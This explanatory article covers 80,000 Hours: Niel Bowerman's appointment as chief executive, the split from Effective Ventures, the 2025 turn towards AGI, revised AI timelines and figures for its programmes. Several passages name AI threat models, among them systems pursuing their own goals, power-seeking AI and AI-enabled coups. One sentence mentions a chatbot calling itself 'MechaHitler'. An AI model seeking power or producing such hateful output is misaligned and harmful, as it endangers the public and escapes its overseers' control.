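# Niel Bowerman's appointment as CEO of 80,000 Hours and the organisation's shift to AGI

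## How 80,000 Hours came to appoint Niel Bowerman

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives free research and advice to people who want to do good with their careers. It runs a website, a podcast, a video channel, a job board, a one-to-one advising service and a headhunting service that sends hiring managers lists of candidates. Niel Bowerman became its chief executive in January 2024, after more than a year of interim leadership. In March 2025, the organisation announced that it would devote its proactive work to helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well.

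Benjamin Todd and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in Oxford in 2011. According to its "About" page, the organisation began with a lecture on which careers do the most good, after which several people in the audience changed their plans and several asked for an organisation. It gained a full-time team in 2012. The name is roughly the number of working hours in a career (40 years of 50 weeks of 40 hours). By 2026 it had more than 50 staff and got most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

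Both founders became leading figures in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to help others most, and acts on the answer. 80,000 Hours still counts itself part of EA, though its audience is now much wider than the movement. It also shares EA's approach to choosing cause areas, the movement's term for problems one might take up, such as pandemics, global health or factory farming. On its strategy page, 80,000 Hours describes itself as cause-neutral, meaning that it picks cause areas by expected impact, with no prior loyalty to any. It adds that its activities would change if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem. AI has topped its list since 2016.

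Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work about as well as people or better. Estimates of when it will arrive are called AI timelines, and they are best stated as probabilities over dates, because a single year does not show how confident the forecaster is. The strategy page describes such systems as "likely by 2040" and potentially much sooner. According to a footnote, that date is deliberately conservative so that the page will not become outdated, and it is not the organisation's current view. Timelines matter a good deal to career advisers because their advice takes years to have an effect. In a December 2023 fundraising post, 80,000 Hours estimated that one to four years pass between a person's main contact with its services and the resulting change of plan.

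### From Todd to an interim chief executive

Todd ran 80,000 Hours for ten years. In its letter to readers about the leadership change, he wrote that he had become less excited about overseeing several parts of its day-to-day operation. He and his colleagues had asked the board to investigate, and the board recommended Howie Lempel, then chief of staff. Todd became president, a role with no set responsibilities that left him free to write and advise on strategy. Lempel became chief executive in May 2022 and told readers he did not expect any major change of direction.

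The handover was orderly and meant to be permanent, but the new arrangement lasted about six months. In November 2022 the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's largest donors. The collapse affected 80,000 Hours because it was not a separate legal entity. It was a "project" of Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities, one British and one American, which also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the giving-pledge organisation Giving What We Can and several others. Effective Ventures explained in a post of 30 January 2023 that the financial and legal problems that followed FTX's collapse arose at the level of the two charities. Neither had ever had a chief executive. The project leads had reported straight to the boards, and board members were now doing managers' work.

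The boards therefore chose one of their project leads, Lempel, who took leave from 80,000 Hours in mid-November to become interim chief executive of EV UK. In December Brenton Mayer, until then director of internal systems, became interim chief executive of 80,000 Hours. EV first announced both appointments in the January post, in which it apologised for the delay in announcing Lempel's role.

80,000 Hours needed an interim chief executive because of a crisis at its parent charities, not because Todd, a founder, had left after ten years. Todd had already handed over to a permanent successor, Lempel. The interim arrangement lasted as long as it did partly because Lempel was on leave and might have come back, so for most of 2023 there was no permanent vacancy to fill. In October 2023, Lempel wrote in *Announcing Rob Gledhill as the new CEO of EV UK* (Lempel, 2023) that he would not return to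 80,000 Hours and was taking a job at Open Philanthropy.

### The selection

On 29 November 2023, 80,000 Hours advertised the job of chief executive on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The first duty it listed was setting the strategy, including which audiences to address, what to recommend to them and which measures of impact to pursue. It also said that an internal appointment was more likely than not, and invited people to express interest in whichever job that would leave vacant. The deadline was 10 December, eleven days after the advertisement appeared.

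Five people made the choice, and all of them had ties to 80,000 Hours or to groups close to it. Rob Wiblin hosts its podcast, so he was helping to choose the head of his own workplace. MacAskill is a co-founder and sat on the board of EV UK in January 2023. The organisation's *Meet the team* page lists Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, as an external adviser, and she joined the organisation's governing board in 2019. Simran Dhaliwal is chief executive of Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and was itself an EV project. Max Daniel had worked since November 2022 at Open Philanthropy, which was then paying 80% of 80,000 Hours' general budget.

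The committee members knew the work, and any chief executive would need the confidence of the staff, the founders and the main funder. But nobody on the committee came from outside EA, and at least two of the five, Wiblin and MacAskill, had worked in the same small organisations as Bowerman. The boards of EV US and EV UK, which had to approve the choice and did, were the only outside check, and a limited one.

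Rob Wiblin's *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours* (2024) gives the fullest account of the process. The committee considered three internal candidates, dozens of people whom others had suggested, and dozens more who applied. It scored the leading candidates on eight qualities: sound judgement, hard work, resilience when circumstances change, ease with people, the ability to inspire others, skill in getting the most out of colleagues, commitment to the organisation's mission, and a thorough knowledge of how it works.

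The scores drew on several kinds of evidence. Directors at 80,000 Hours described the organisation's general situation, staff answered surveys, and candidates did work tests at home and wrote assessments of their biggest successes and mistakes. The committee also consulted Michelle Hutchinson, who ran the advising programme, and both former chief executives, Todd and Lempel. By then Lempel had accepted his job with the main funder.

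This procedure is more careful than those of many small charities, and work tests make it harder to appoint somebody on reputation alone. It still favoured insiders, because an outside applicant would have struggled to score well on knowledge of the organisation, and the committee would learn far more from staff surveys about internal candidates than about external ones. Wiblin did not publish scores or weights or name the other two internal candidates, so outsiders cannot tell how close the contest was. He wrote only that the committee agreed on Bowerman "by the end of its deliberations".

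Some of the reasons he gave were about Bowerman's character. Bowerman had been candid with the committee about his weaknesses, and he sought out frank feedback and acted on it. Other reasons concerned his record inside 80,000 Hours. He often started useful projects and then handed them to other people, which the committee thought a strength in a chief executive. He had helped oversee the growth of the job board, which by then listed about 400 jobs a month and had helped fill at least 200 roles that the organisation knew of. He had also helped the advising team nearly double the number of calls it completed in a year. Whole teams produced these results, and Bowerman's share can't be determined from the announcement.

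Of the committee's reasons, the most important for what came later was its belief that Bowerman's drive would help him "shift its strategy to keep up with events in the world". It also praised his use of evidence in hard strategic decisions. The committee therefore expected and wanted a change of strategy, but the announcement does not show that it appointed Bowerman in order to concentrate on AGI. Wiblin did not tie the remark about strategy to AI, which comes up only in a mention of an article Bowerman had written in 2019 about working on AI policy in the United States. Bowerman's own message referred to "some of the world's most pressing problems" without singling any out. The new direction came fourteen months later.

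Bowerman had originally planned to become a climate adviser to governments or campaign groups. He took a doctorate in climate physics at Oxford, served on Barack Obama's energy and environment policy team and advised the office of the president of the Maldives on climate science. According to 80,000 Hours' *Niel Bowerman* profile, a Giving What We Can event in Oxford made him rethink that plan. He helped to set up 80,000 Hours, co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (or, according to the profile, its outreach group) and became assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, where he worked on operations, fundraising and media relations. He joined the staff of 80,000 Hours in 2017. By his own account on the EA Forum, he directed its one-to-one programmes and job board, and later special projects.

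Mayer welcomed the choice and expected to stay on as chief operations officer. By 2026 he was director of special projects, Bowerman's former job.

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours wrote that the run of changes and temporary arrangements had created uncertainty and made ambitious, long-term plans harder to make. It added that there had been enough stability since Bowerman's appointment to develop a strategic focus. The organisation made this judgement in retrospect and gave no figures for it, and it said the review was framed more positively than it would otherwise have been. Its fundraising post from December 2023 supports part of the account, however. In that post, 80,000 Hours asked donors for $1.2 million towards only nine months of its general budget, explaining that the next chief executive should have a say in anything longer. It also mentioned underspending and reduced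 expansion during 2023, but did not attribute either to the lack of a permanent leader.

In 2023, under Mayer, the organisation restarted its headhunting service, which it had paused in 2021, and published a second edition of its career guide. In its two-year review, published that March, 80,000 Hours (2023) complained of spending substantially more time liaising with its parent organisation. By the end of the year it had decided to leave its parent.

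### Leaving Effective Ventures

80,000 Hours had thought about becoming independent before the crisis. *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation*, which it published in December 2023, dates the decisive investigation to May of that year but adds that the organisation had considered leaving at various points over the previous three years. It argues that a separate body could have a governing structure that matched its purpose, design operations to suit its own staff, and depend less on other entities whose troubles might bring it financial, legal or reputational harm. 80,000 Hours had already lost its chief executive in 2022 because of a problem at its parent.

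80,000 Hours would soon have had to leave EV anyway. That same month, Zachary Robinson announced in *EV updates: FTX settlement and the future of EV* that all of EV's projects would become independent.

The separation took until 1 April 2025 and produced two British entities. According to *80,000 Hours completes spin-out from Effective Ventures* (80,000 Hours, 2025), 80,000 Hours Limited runs the programmes and their supporting operations, while 80,000 Hours Foundation handles donations and owns the intellectual property. The foundation is a registered charity, but the limited company is a non-profit without charity registration.

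When a reader asked why 80,000 Hours needed two entities rather than one, Inés Fernandez of 80,000 Hours cited charity law and tax. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, does not regard some of the organisation's work as clearly charitable, such as advising people who are considering jobs at for-profit companies. A charity alone would have had to restrict that work. A non-charitable company could have done it, but donations to it would have been much less tax-efficient. Having both entities lets 80,000 Hours do the work and still receive tax-efficient donations, provided the charity funds only clearly charitable work. Fernandez conceded that the arrangement is more complex.

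Each entity has its own board. The company's first five directors included Konstantin Sietzy of the UK government's AI Security Institute; Emma Abele, a former chief executive of METR, which tests what AI systems can do; and Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, who had once managed the advising team. The charity's three trustees were Susan Shi, EV's general counsel; Katie Hearsum, Longview's chief operating officer; and Anna Weldon of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former EV board member who sits on the boards of both entities. 80,000 Hours thus became legally independent of EV, but the people overseeing it still came largely from the same funder and group of organisations.

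80,000 Hours told its users that it did not expect independence to change its programmes. This is consistent with the order of events, since it announced its focus on AGI in March 2025, while it was still legally a project of EV, and the two new entities took over that existing strategy.

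## The argument for concentrating on AGI

AI had been at the top of 80,000 Hours' list of problems for about eight years when Bowerman took over, but the organisation's effort on it had varied over time and between programmes. Its advisers already gave priority to people who wanted to reduce risks from AI, while its podcast covered a much wider range of topics. In the EA Forum discussion of 80,000 Hours' March 2025 announcement, Arden Koehler, who led the web programme, wrote that the website did a poor job of conveying that AGI might come soon or that it might bring several kinds of danger.

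In another comment there, Chana Messinger, who had joined a month earlier to run the video programme, wrote that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the change for more than a year. If so, the discussions began by about March 2024, within two months or so of Bowerman's appointment and possibly before it. Messinger was not on the staff then, so the account is second-hand, but it makes the shift look less like a sudden reaction to the excitement about AI in early 2025.

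### The case made in March 2025

80,000 Hours argued that AGI may arrive soon, that it carries large risks, and that few people are working on those risks. It also argued that the laws and norms that will govern AI are still unsettled, and that it can move more people into the work before they are settled.

80,000 Hours said that AGI by 2030 was "plausible", and that this was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It referred readers to other sources instead of trying to prove the point in the post. These were forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, research by Epoch AI on what might limit the growth of AI training, the views of people inside the leading AI companies, and a review of the arguments by the research group Convergence Analysis.

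One reader objected strongly to the Metaculus forecast because a system could satisfy the question by passing some benchmarks and assembling a model car, without showing that it could do a job lasting days or weeks. Bowerman agreed that the question was "a mediocre proxy for AGI" and said he had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. He added that his staff mostly used a Google DeepMind definition, and that AI might become strategically important before meeting it, for example by automating AI research.

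80,000 Hours said little about the risks in the post. Todd sets them out in *Why AGI could be here soon*, his 80,000 Hours primer for job-seekers. He ranks loss of control over AI systems first, followed by concentration of power, new biological weapons, and less familiar problems such as the moral status of digital minds. He estimates that a few thousand people work full time on these problems, compared with millions in fields such as climate change and international development. On timing, he claims only that the chance of an AI-driven explosion in technology before 2030 is "high enough to act on". If the stakes are as high as he thinks, even a one-in-five chance would justify a great deal of work, so the argument doesn't depend on AGI by 2030 being more likely than not.

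### From ranking AI first to covering little else

80,000 Hours compares problems by their importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much difference extra work would make). The claims that AI's risks are large, that few people work on them and that the laws are unsettled address these criteria, and together they are enough to put AI at the top of the list even if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030. 80,000 Hours put AI first in 2016, and as late as 2020 most of its staff would have given a later date for AGI than they did in 2025.

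Believing that AI is the most pressing problem does not by itself justify ending new work on other problems, and 80,000 Hours held that view for years while still publishing on factory farming. Its reason for stopping was that it did not have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, which it wanted to do before anything else. This shortage also explains why the shift affected articles more than the job board. An article on global health takes a writer away from AI, whereas adding a global health vacancy hardly slows the search for AI vacancies.

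Besides scarcity, the argument depends on the assumption that 80,000 Hours' next article about AI would do more good than one about something else, even after it had covered the main points about AI. Koehler's defence was that careers differ enormously in their impact, partly because of the problems people choose, so 80,000 Hours could lose some of its audience and still do more good overall. That could well be right, but the claim needs an estimate, and 80,000 Hours gave none in the announcement, where it described the decision as "taking a bet".

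Short timelines matter most here. If AGI were thirty years away, an organisation short of writers could hire some, cover AI properly and then return to its other subjects. If AGI might be five years away, it may not have time to do that. Koehler cited urgency as one reason for not setting up a separate organisation for AI careers. She also argued that honesty requires a site that promises people the key information for a high-impact career to tell them prominently that AGI may be close. The honesty argument is a good reason to rewrite the home page, but a much weaker one for giving up research into other careers.

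80,000 Hours tried to limit the cost by leaving its old articles and podcast episodes online and by pointing to other organisations, such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, that advise on other problems. It also invited people to found new ones, for instance for careers in biosecurity or nuclear security. Even so, it acknowledged that the areas it was leaving would become more neglected. (The readers who objected thought this cost much larger than 80,000 Hours did.)

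### The plan for 2025

80,000 Hours set itself four goals for 2025. The first was for staff to form deeper views about the biggest risks from advanced AI and what to do about them, by spending more time studying the subject. The second was to explain to the public why and how to help, through articles, the podcast and videos. The third was to connect users with jobs by expanding headhunting, approaching promising people directly and drawing more attention to the best vacancies. The fourth was to change its own culture by working faster, automating more and hiring more staff, above all to produce content. 80,000 Hours presented the goals as a way of keeping itself accountable but attached no numbers to them, so outsiders had no agreed way to judge whether it had met them.

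Staff would choose what to work on by asking "How much does this work help make AI go better?" rather than how closely a subject was related to AI. An article on preventing pandemics can qualify if AI makes engineered pandemics more likely, and general advice on building skills can qualify if it helps people into useful AI jobs. An article about a clever commercial use of AI would probably not qualify. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that many cases would be judgement calls. One of its examples was its recent material on mirror biology (the possible creation of organisms from mirror-image molecules), which describes a severe danger but has no direct connection to AI.

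Besides the old content, 80,000 Hours kept non-AI vacancies on its job board, with a higher bar for including them, and went ahead with a commercially published edition of its career guide. The book was nearly ready, and the organisation expected it to bring in new readers and get them thinking about impact. 80,000 Hours ruled out almost everything else, telling readers to assume it would publish no new articles unrelated to AGI "for the foreseeable future".

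80,000 Hours also said it might reconsider if it learned something new about the course of AI or about its own ability to have an impact under the new strategy, and that it would revisit its goals after 2025. But the focus on AGI was now the default, with a "reasonably high threshold" for changing it, and the organisation was still planning to work out which signs would count as warnings. Some readers wanted it to set a condition for reversal in advance, but the announcement did not include one.

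### How "by 2030" became "within the next decade"

The web version of 80,000 Hours' announcement, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, contained the phrase "AGI by 2030" through January 2026 and has since read "AGI within the next decade". In a note, 80,000 Hours explains that it still considers AGI by 2030 plausible, but now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gives each period a probability below 50%.

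80,000 Hours holds that AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but gives each period a probability below 50%. It must therefore think that AGI will probably not arrive by 2030, and it leaves some chance that AGI will arrive after 2035 or never. The note is otherwise compatible with a wide range of forecasts. The chance of AGI by 2035 would be 25% if the probabilities for the two periods were 10% and 15%, and 85% if they were 40% and 45%.

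80,000 Hours never put a figure on "plausible", so nobody can calculate how far it changed its mind either. The change may have been small, since 80,000 Hours (2025) had already told newsletter subscribers in June 2025 that there was "a good chance" AGI would not arrive by 2030. Either way, its strategy stayed the same.

The new wording came when many forecasters had pushed back their dates for AGI. In a podcast episode from the end of January, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) tried to explain why. In late 2024 OpenAI had introduced the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies trained such models on mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the result. Many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier tasks, but it mostly did not. The models became much better at mathematics but still could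 not be trusted to book a flight.

Wiblin also reported that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from letting the models think for longer. This takes extra computing power for every question, and companies could not multiply that again without far more chips. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the new kind of training might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the older kind. Over 2025, the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033. But Wiblin was not very confident in his own explanation, because AI companies had repeatedly run into diminishing returns from one method and then found another.

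In a sequel recorded on 3 July, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) began by admitting that the January episode might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. Coding agents had become useful about a year earlier than he expected. AI companies' revenue had grown rapidly, Anthropic reported that its models were speeding up its own research, and a very large new model had brought a sudden jump in ability. He also took back part of his argument about cost, because Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found that AI still completed tasks for about 3% of what a human would charge, even as the tasks grew longer.

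AI's performance on messy work pointed towards longer timelines. An AI system put in charge of a real café in Stockholm hired staff and dealt with the Swedish bureaucracy, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no means of cooking them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On balance, Wiblin shortened his timelines by about a year. In January he had thought fully automated AI research was imaginable in 2028 and plausible in 2029 or 2030. In July he thought it was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028.

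He still saw a real chance of a slower path lasting into the mid-2030s, and he named the unknowns that divide optimists from sceptics. Nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without human help, or whether present methods can teach it to be original and to learn from a few examples. It is also unclear how much training on tasks with checkable answers helps with other tasks. Even if AI replaced every researcher at a company, it might speed up progress only modestly, because the company would lack the computing power to run all the experiments.

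By October 2026, when Todd updated 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, AI had solved hundreds of important mathematical problems, many of which had been open for decades. It could also complete about half of a set of technical tasks that take human experts more than 16 hours. At 80% reliability, it could only handle tasks of about three hours, and it was still weaker at ill-defined work that depends on a lot of context.

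Todd roughly estimated a 40% chance of a "fast" scenario, in which AI transforms the world within the next few years, a 30% chance of a "medium" one before 2036, and 30% for everything else. He warned that these figures could move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. They seem to put the scenarios in the opposite order to the organisation's note, where the early 2030s are more likely. But the two may be compatible, because Todd's fast scenario has no firm end date, and on the forecasts he cites for it, AI might not surpass human experts until 2033.

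He also gives a reason to watch 2028 to 2032 in particular. The computing power available for AI has been growing about threefold a year, partly because AI has taken a rising share of the world's advanced chips, and that share can't rise for ever. From about 2029, chip production might grow by only 20% a year and chip efficiency by 30%, so computing power would grow by roughly 50% a year. The supply of researchers will run short too. So either AI becomes good enough to keep its own progress going by about 2032, or progress slows and the chance of AGI in any given year falls. If Todd is right, the early 2030s would be a natural time for 80,000 Hours to review its strategy.

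### The strategy statement of May 2026

In its strategy statement of May 2026, 80,000 Hours does not mention 2030 at all. It gives five reasons for its focus:

- AI is advancing rapidly, and systems that can do the most economically valuable cognitive work will likely exist by 2040.
- Such systems could transform the world quickly and pose challenges for which nobody is ready.
- The possible outcomes include human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.
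- Only a few thousand people work on the problem.
- Laws, norms and institutions around AI are still forming, so people can influence them now.

These premises are close to those of March 2025, but the date is ten years later. The date is deliberately conservative, so the organisation evidently thinks its case holds even for someone who doesn't accept an earlier one.

In the statement, 80,000 Hours also names extreme concentration of power and AI-enabled biological risks, along with AI systems that pursue their own goals, and mentions that AI could make it easier for people to carry out a coup. This range of risks strengthens the case, because a reader who doubts that AI will ever try to seize power can still worry about how a general or a terrorist might use it. The moral assumptions are more demanding. 80,000 Hours counts improving the prospects of all future generations among the most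 important things anyone can do, and a reader who gives future generations much less weight has less reason to put preventing extinction so far ahead of relieving present suffering.

When 80,000 Hours claims to be cause-neutral, it is describing what it would do if its beliefs changed, and nobody can test that while they stay the same. In September 2026 the menu on its page *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among its "core problems", but keeping them on a menu takes almost no effort. The greater difficulty is that an organisation doing little or no research into other careers has fewer chances to discover that one of them has become more important.

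Short timelines matter very little to the case for ranking AI first, but more to the case for doing almost nothing else. The relevant period for that second case is a decade or so rather than the years before 2030. In January, when forecasts were at their longest, Wiblin argued that even ten years is not a comfortable amount of time to prepare for AGI. Believing that AGI is many decades away would undermine the strategy far more than the shift in forecasts from 2030 to 2035 did.

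Very short timelines would be a problem for a career adviser, because the organisation's advice can take up to four years to change a person's plans. A student who discovered 80,000 Hours in 2025 might not switch careers until 2029. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours concluded that programmes with faster effects, such as headhunting, had become more attractive. Todd argues in the primer that unusually good opportunities would probably continue for one to ten years after AGI arrived. If he is wrong, slow work such as writing career guides would help most in a world where AGI comes in the 2030s, late enough for the advice to take effect.

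## What changed in the programmes and what the figures show

After the March 2025 announcement, people asked 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism what they could still expect from each programme. Bowerman answered on the EA Forum with a list of tentative plans. The website would change most, with no new articles on subjects other than AI. He expected about 80% of podcast episodes to be about AI, compared with about 40% over the previous two years. The job board would probably list fewer vacancies in global health, climate change and animal welfare. Advisers would talk to much the same people, and headhunting would hardly change, since it had never had enough staff to cover anything but AI.

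Many of the changes that look like part of the 2025 shift began before it. 80,000 Hours had restarted headhunting in 2023, chosen Penguin Random House to publish its career guide in 2024, decided in mid-2024 to set up a video programme, and moved its podcast to video late that year. It cut its advertising budget after March 2025, but it did so because of a study of what the advertising had achieved. The figures are therefore a poor test of the new strategy. The biggest jump in audience came from video, and 80,000 Hours would probably have had a video programme even without the new strategy.

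### Staff, spending and audience

Most of the figures up to mid-2025 come from the review that 80,000 Hours published that September. The organisation was not raising money at the time and had considered skipping the review, but settled on a short version. It said the review's framing was positive partly because problems are hard to write about clearly, and partly because the programme updates focused on recent months, which had gone fairly well.

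| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 24.1 | 34.0 | 36.8 |
| Costs | $6.66M | $9.09M | $10.38M |
| Engagement hours | 445,955 | 531,374 | 578,733 |
| Cost per engagement hour | $14.93 | $17.11 | $17.94 |

Engagement hours are the organisation's estimate of the time people spend reading, watching or hearing its content. The last row divides costs by hours, as Vasco Grilo did in a comment on the forum version of the review. Costs rose by 56% in two years and hours by 30%, so the average cost per hour rose by about a fifth. The hours added between 2022 and 2024 cost about $28 each.

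The ratio is crude, so it is only weak evidence of poor value. The costs include advising, headhunting and the job board, none of which adds to the hours. The hours also exclude most of the time that came from paid marketing. 80,000 Hours notes in its 2026 strategy that an additional user of its website, job board, podcast or videos costs it almost nothing. A single popular film can therefore lower the average cost per hour even if no programme has become better at changing careers. Something like this happened in 2025. By the time of the review, engagement hours for the year were already more than double the 2024 total, mainly because of video.

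According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025, the organisation had grown to 50 staff by early 2026. Operations was the largest team, with 15 people, followed by career services (advising, headhunting and the job board) with 12, the podcast with seven, the website with six and video with four. The organisation grew partly because, after becoming independent, its operations team had to take over finance, personnel and governance work that Effective Ventures (EV) used to do. The earlier figures include contractors and a share of EV's operations staff, so 37 and 50 are not directly comparable.

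Koehler (2026) advertised eight more jobs in May and called staff capacity one of the organisation's biggest bottlenecks. When a reader asked why it had only 50 people after 15 years, the reply from 80,000 Hours was that it had probably been too attached to hiring slowly, and that several changes of chief executive had made hiring harder. It now regarded the slow growth as a likely mistake. The explanation about chief executives fits the table badly. Staffing grew by 41% in 2023, under Mayer as interim chief executive, and by 8% in 2024, Bowerman's first year. (People hired late in 2022 would count in full only in 2023, which may account for some of the difference.)

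### The website and the book

The web team added a section on AI careers, including the case that AGI could arrive by 2030. It published profiles of three problems: AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse of AI, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over more of what they do. It also rewrote much of its article on power-seeking AI and reordered its list of the world's most pressing problems. By November 2026, the 80,000 Hours website menu listed nine AI-focused career paths and eight others, including journalism, nuclear weapons safety and earning to give.

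Visits to the site rose from 4.6 million in 2022 to 6.6 million in 2024, then fell in 2025. 80,000 Hours attributes the fall mainly to reduced spending on attracting newsletter subscribers, which is plausible because the newsletter sends people to the site. But the organisation narrowed its subject matter and cut its marketing budget within months of each other, and total visits don't show how many readers left because they no longer found anything new on the problems they cared about.

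The broadest release from 80,000 Hours since the shift is Todd's book *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, which Penguin Random House published in late May 2026. Todd had spent most of a year revising the career guide. The book has two new chapters on AI, one about the job market and one arguing that AI is the most pressing issue facing society. 80,000 Hours otherwise describes it as a "cause-agnostic introduction" to finding satisfying and useful work, with the same structure as before. The self-published 2017 edition had about 60,000 readers, and Penguin hoped to reach about 200,000 within two years.

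Penguin advertises the book as an instant *Sunday Times* bestseller and promises readers an "AI-proof career", a different appeal from asking them to help prevent a catastrophe. Publishers Weekly described it in a review as a "deeply researched update". Bestseller status reflects early sales, and most of the book's effect on careers would come later, since readers usually need a year or more to change their plans.

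### Podcast and video

The podcast's audience was growing before its subject matter narrowed. Listening and watching time rose by 22% in 2024, to about 375,000 hours. Nearly all the growth came from video, while time on audio platforms stayed flat. In March 2025, the month of the announcement, the podcast beat its monthly record by 43%, too early for the new strategy to have contributed much. In June it beat the new record by 59%. By then YouTube accounted for 64% of listening and watching time, up from 20% in 2024. 80,000 Hours cautioned that its YouTube audience might be less engaged than its other audiences.

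The shift affected the podcast's staffing. Michelle Hutchinson moved from running the advising programme to running the podcast, which gave Wiblin more time to record, and the team hired two more hosts to cover AI more fully. It also began making explainers in which a host talks straight to the camera. By August 2026 the team had four hosts and had changed its name to the studio team.

The video programme has by far the largest audience. Its YouTube channel, AI in Context, launched in July 2025 with a 34-minute film presented by Aric Floyd about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but the film got nearly two million in its first week and passed ten million in 2026. A second film, released in October 2025, was about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

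In a retrospective that December, Messinger put the cost of the first film at about $160,000 including staff time, for 1.4 million hours of viewing, or 11 cents an hour. The second cost about $174,000 for 419,000 hours, which she gives as 39 cents an hour, though her totals work out to nearly 42. An hour of viewing seems to cost a tiny fraction of the $18 that 80,000 Hours spent per engagement hour in 2024.

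The first film's value for money depends on how an hour of viewing compares with an hour of reading the website. Messinger thought it reasonable to value an hour of viewing at between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour of reading, because viewers are less likely to be the people 80,000 Hours wants to reach and probably pay less attention. Most viewers, though, would never have found the organisation otherwise. At a third, the film was worth about 470,000 hours of reading, three times the website's total for 2024. At a three-hundredth, it was worth about 4,700 hours, or 3% of that total, with each hour costing $34. Messinger wrote that even this would be towards the cheaper end of what 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile, but she did not give the range.

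An outside estimate had the same problem. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, a 2025 EA Forum post, multiplies viewing time by three ratings: how valuable the audience is, how well the message comes across, and how far the evaluator agrees with it. It puts the cost of the first AI in Context film at $126,000, about a fifth less than Messinger did, mostly because it uses a lower figure for staff time. The ratings affect the results much more than that difference does. One creator whose channel had received an overall quality score of 0.2 replied with his own estimate of 2.7, and a difference of that size can reorder the whole ranking.

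A commenter from an animal charity evaluator asked Messinger what the films were supposed to achieve. She replied that the team had not yet found a final measure of success, so "we don't know how much impact we're having". The video team tried to make the next steps clearer for its third film, about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and built a web page for viewers who want to learn more, gain skills or find opportunities. Counting the viewers who take one of those steps would be a better measure of impact than counting views.

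### The advertising that reached the wrong people

Over two and a half years, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and on sponsoring YouTubers. Results met or exceeded expectations on average, and the newsletter list doubled from 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024. But when 80,000 Hours analysed the effects in the second quarter of 2025, it concluded that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising users cheaply enough. It cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million, kept its book giveaway, and put more effort into content that spreads without paid promotion, starting with video.

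80,000 Hours gave its conclusion in the review but not the cost per promising user, so outsiders cannot check the decision. The decision does show that the organisation will act on bad news about its own work. It is also the best reason to be careful with the video figures. 80,000 Hours stopped paying for one large YouTube audience because it included too few of the right people, then acquired a much larger one whose members it knows little about.

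### Advising and the job board

The advising programme was already turning more people away before the shift. Between 2022 and 2024, applications rose from 5,663 to 9,444 while calls fell from 1,423 to 1,317. In 2025 the team raised its bar again, and Bowerman said it would be higher still for applicants not mainly interested in AI. According to the review, this reduced the number of calls by about 20%. But 80,000 Hours expected to make around 1,400 calls that year, more than in 2024, so the 20% may be relative to the number it would have made under the old bar. Its four advisers planned roughly 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026.

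The team spent some of the time saved approaching people who could contribute to AI safety soon, instead of waiting for them to apply. It also built a chatbot to help people prepare for calls and explore jobs, and by late 2026 the website offered an AI career adviser to anyone, without an application. Users rated the human calls 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness in 2024, slightly higher than in earlier years, but this rating doesn't measure whether the calls led people to careers they wouldn't have chosen otherwise.

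Job board staff began to highlight the vacancies they thought most important for AGI. For global health, climate change and animal welfare, they relied more on automation and on outside evaluators such as GiveWell, which recommends charities. Bowerman acknowledged that coverage might suffer in fields without a good evaluator. The team also tried new ways of ranking vacancies and found that the existing one worked best. The team missed its click target at the end of 2025 because it had prioritised a personalised portal with job recommendations and application tracking.

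Clicks on job board vacancies more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, to 962,000. Employers can better judge whether the right people are clicking, and 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations in late 2025 or soon after. It learned of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about 20.8% of top candidates had come from the job board. Median satisfaction was 8 out of 10, as in 2024. Employers also received more weak applications from the board than before, which 80,000 Hours called "some quality dilution".

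A fifth of the top candidates is a lot for one free website, but the figure comes from only half the organisations surveyed, and those that found the board useful may have been more likely to answer in full. It also depends on employers knowing where their candidates came from. Even if they do, a strong candidate who found a vacancy on the board might otherwise have found it elsewhere soon afterwards. On the other hand, 80,000 Hours thinks that, because of delays and incomplete reporting, the true number of placements through the board could be up to three times the number it has tracked.

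### Headhunting

Headhunting should, in principle, be the easiest programme to connect with results, because each list of candidates goes to an employer with a particular job to fill. 80,000 Hours does not try to persuade candidates or help to assess them. The service first ran from 2018 to January 2021, when 80,000 Hours paused it because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective and it had too many programmes for its size.

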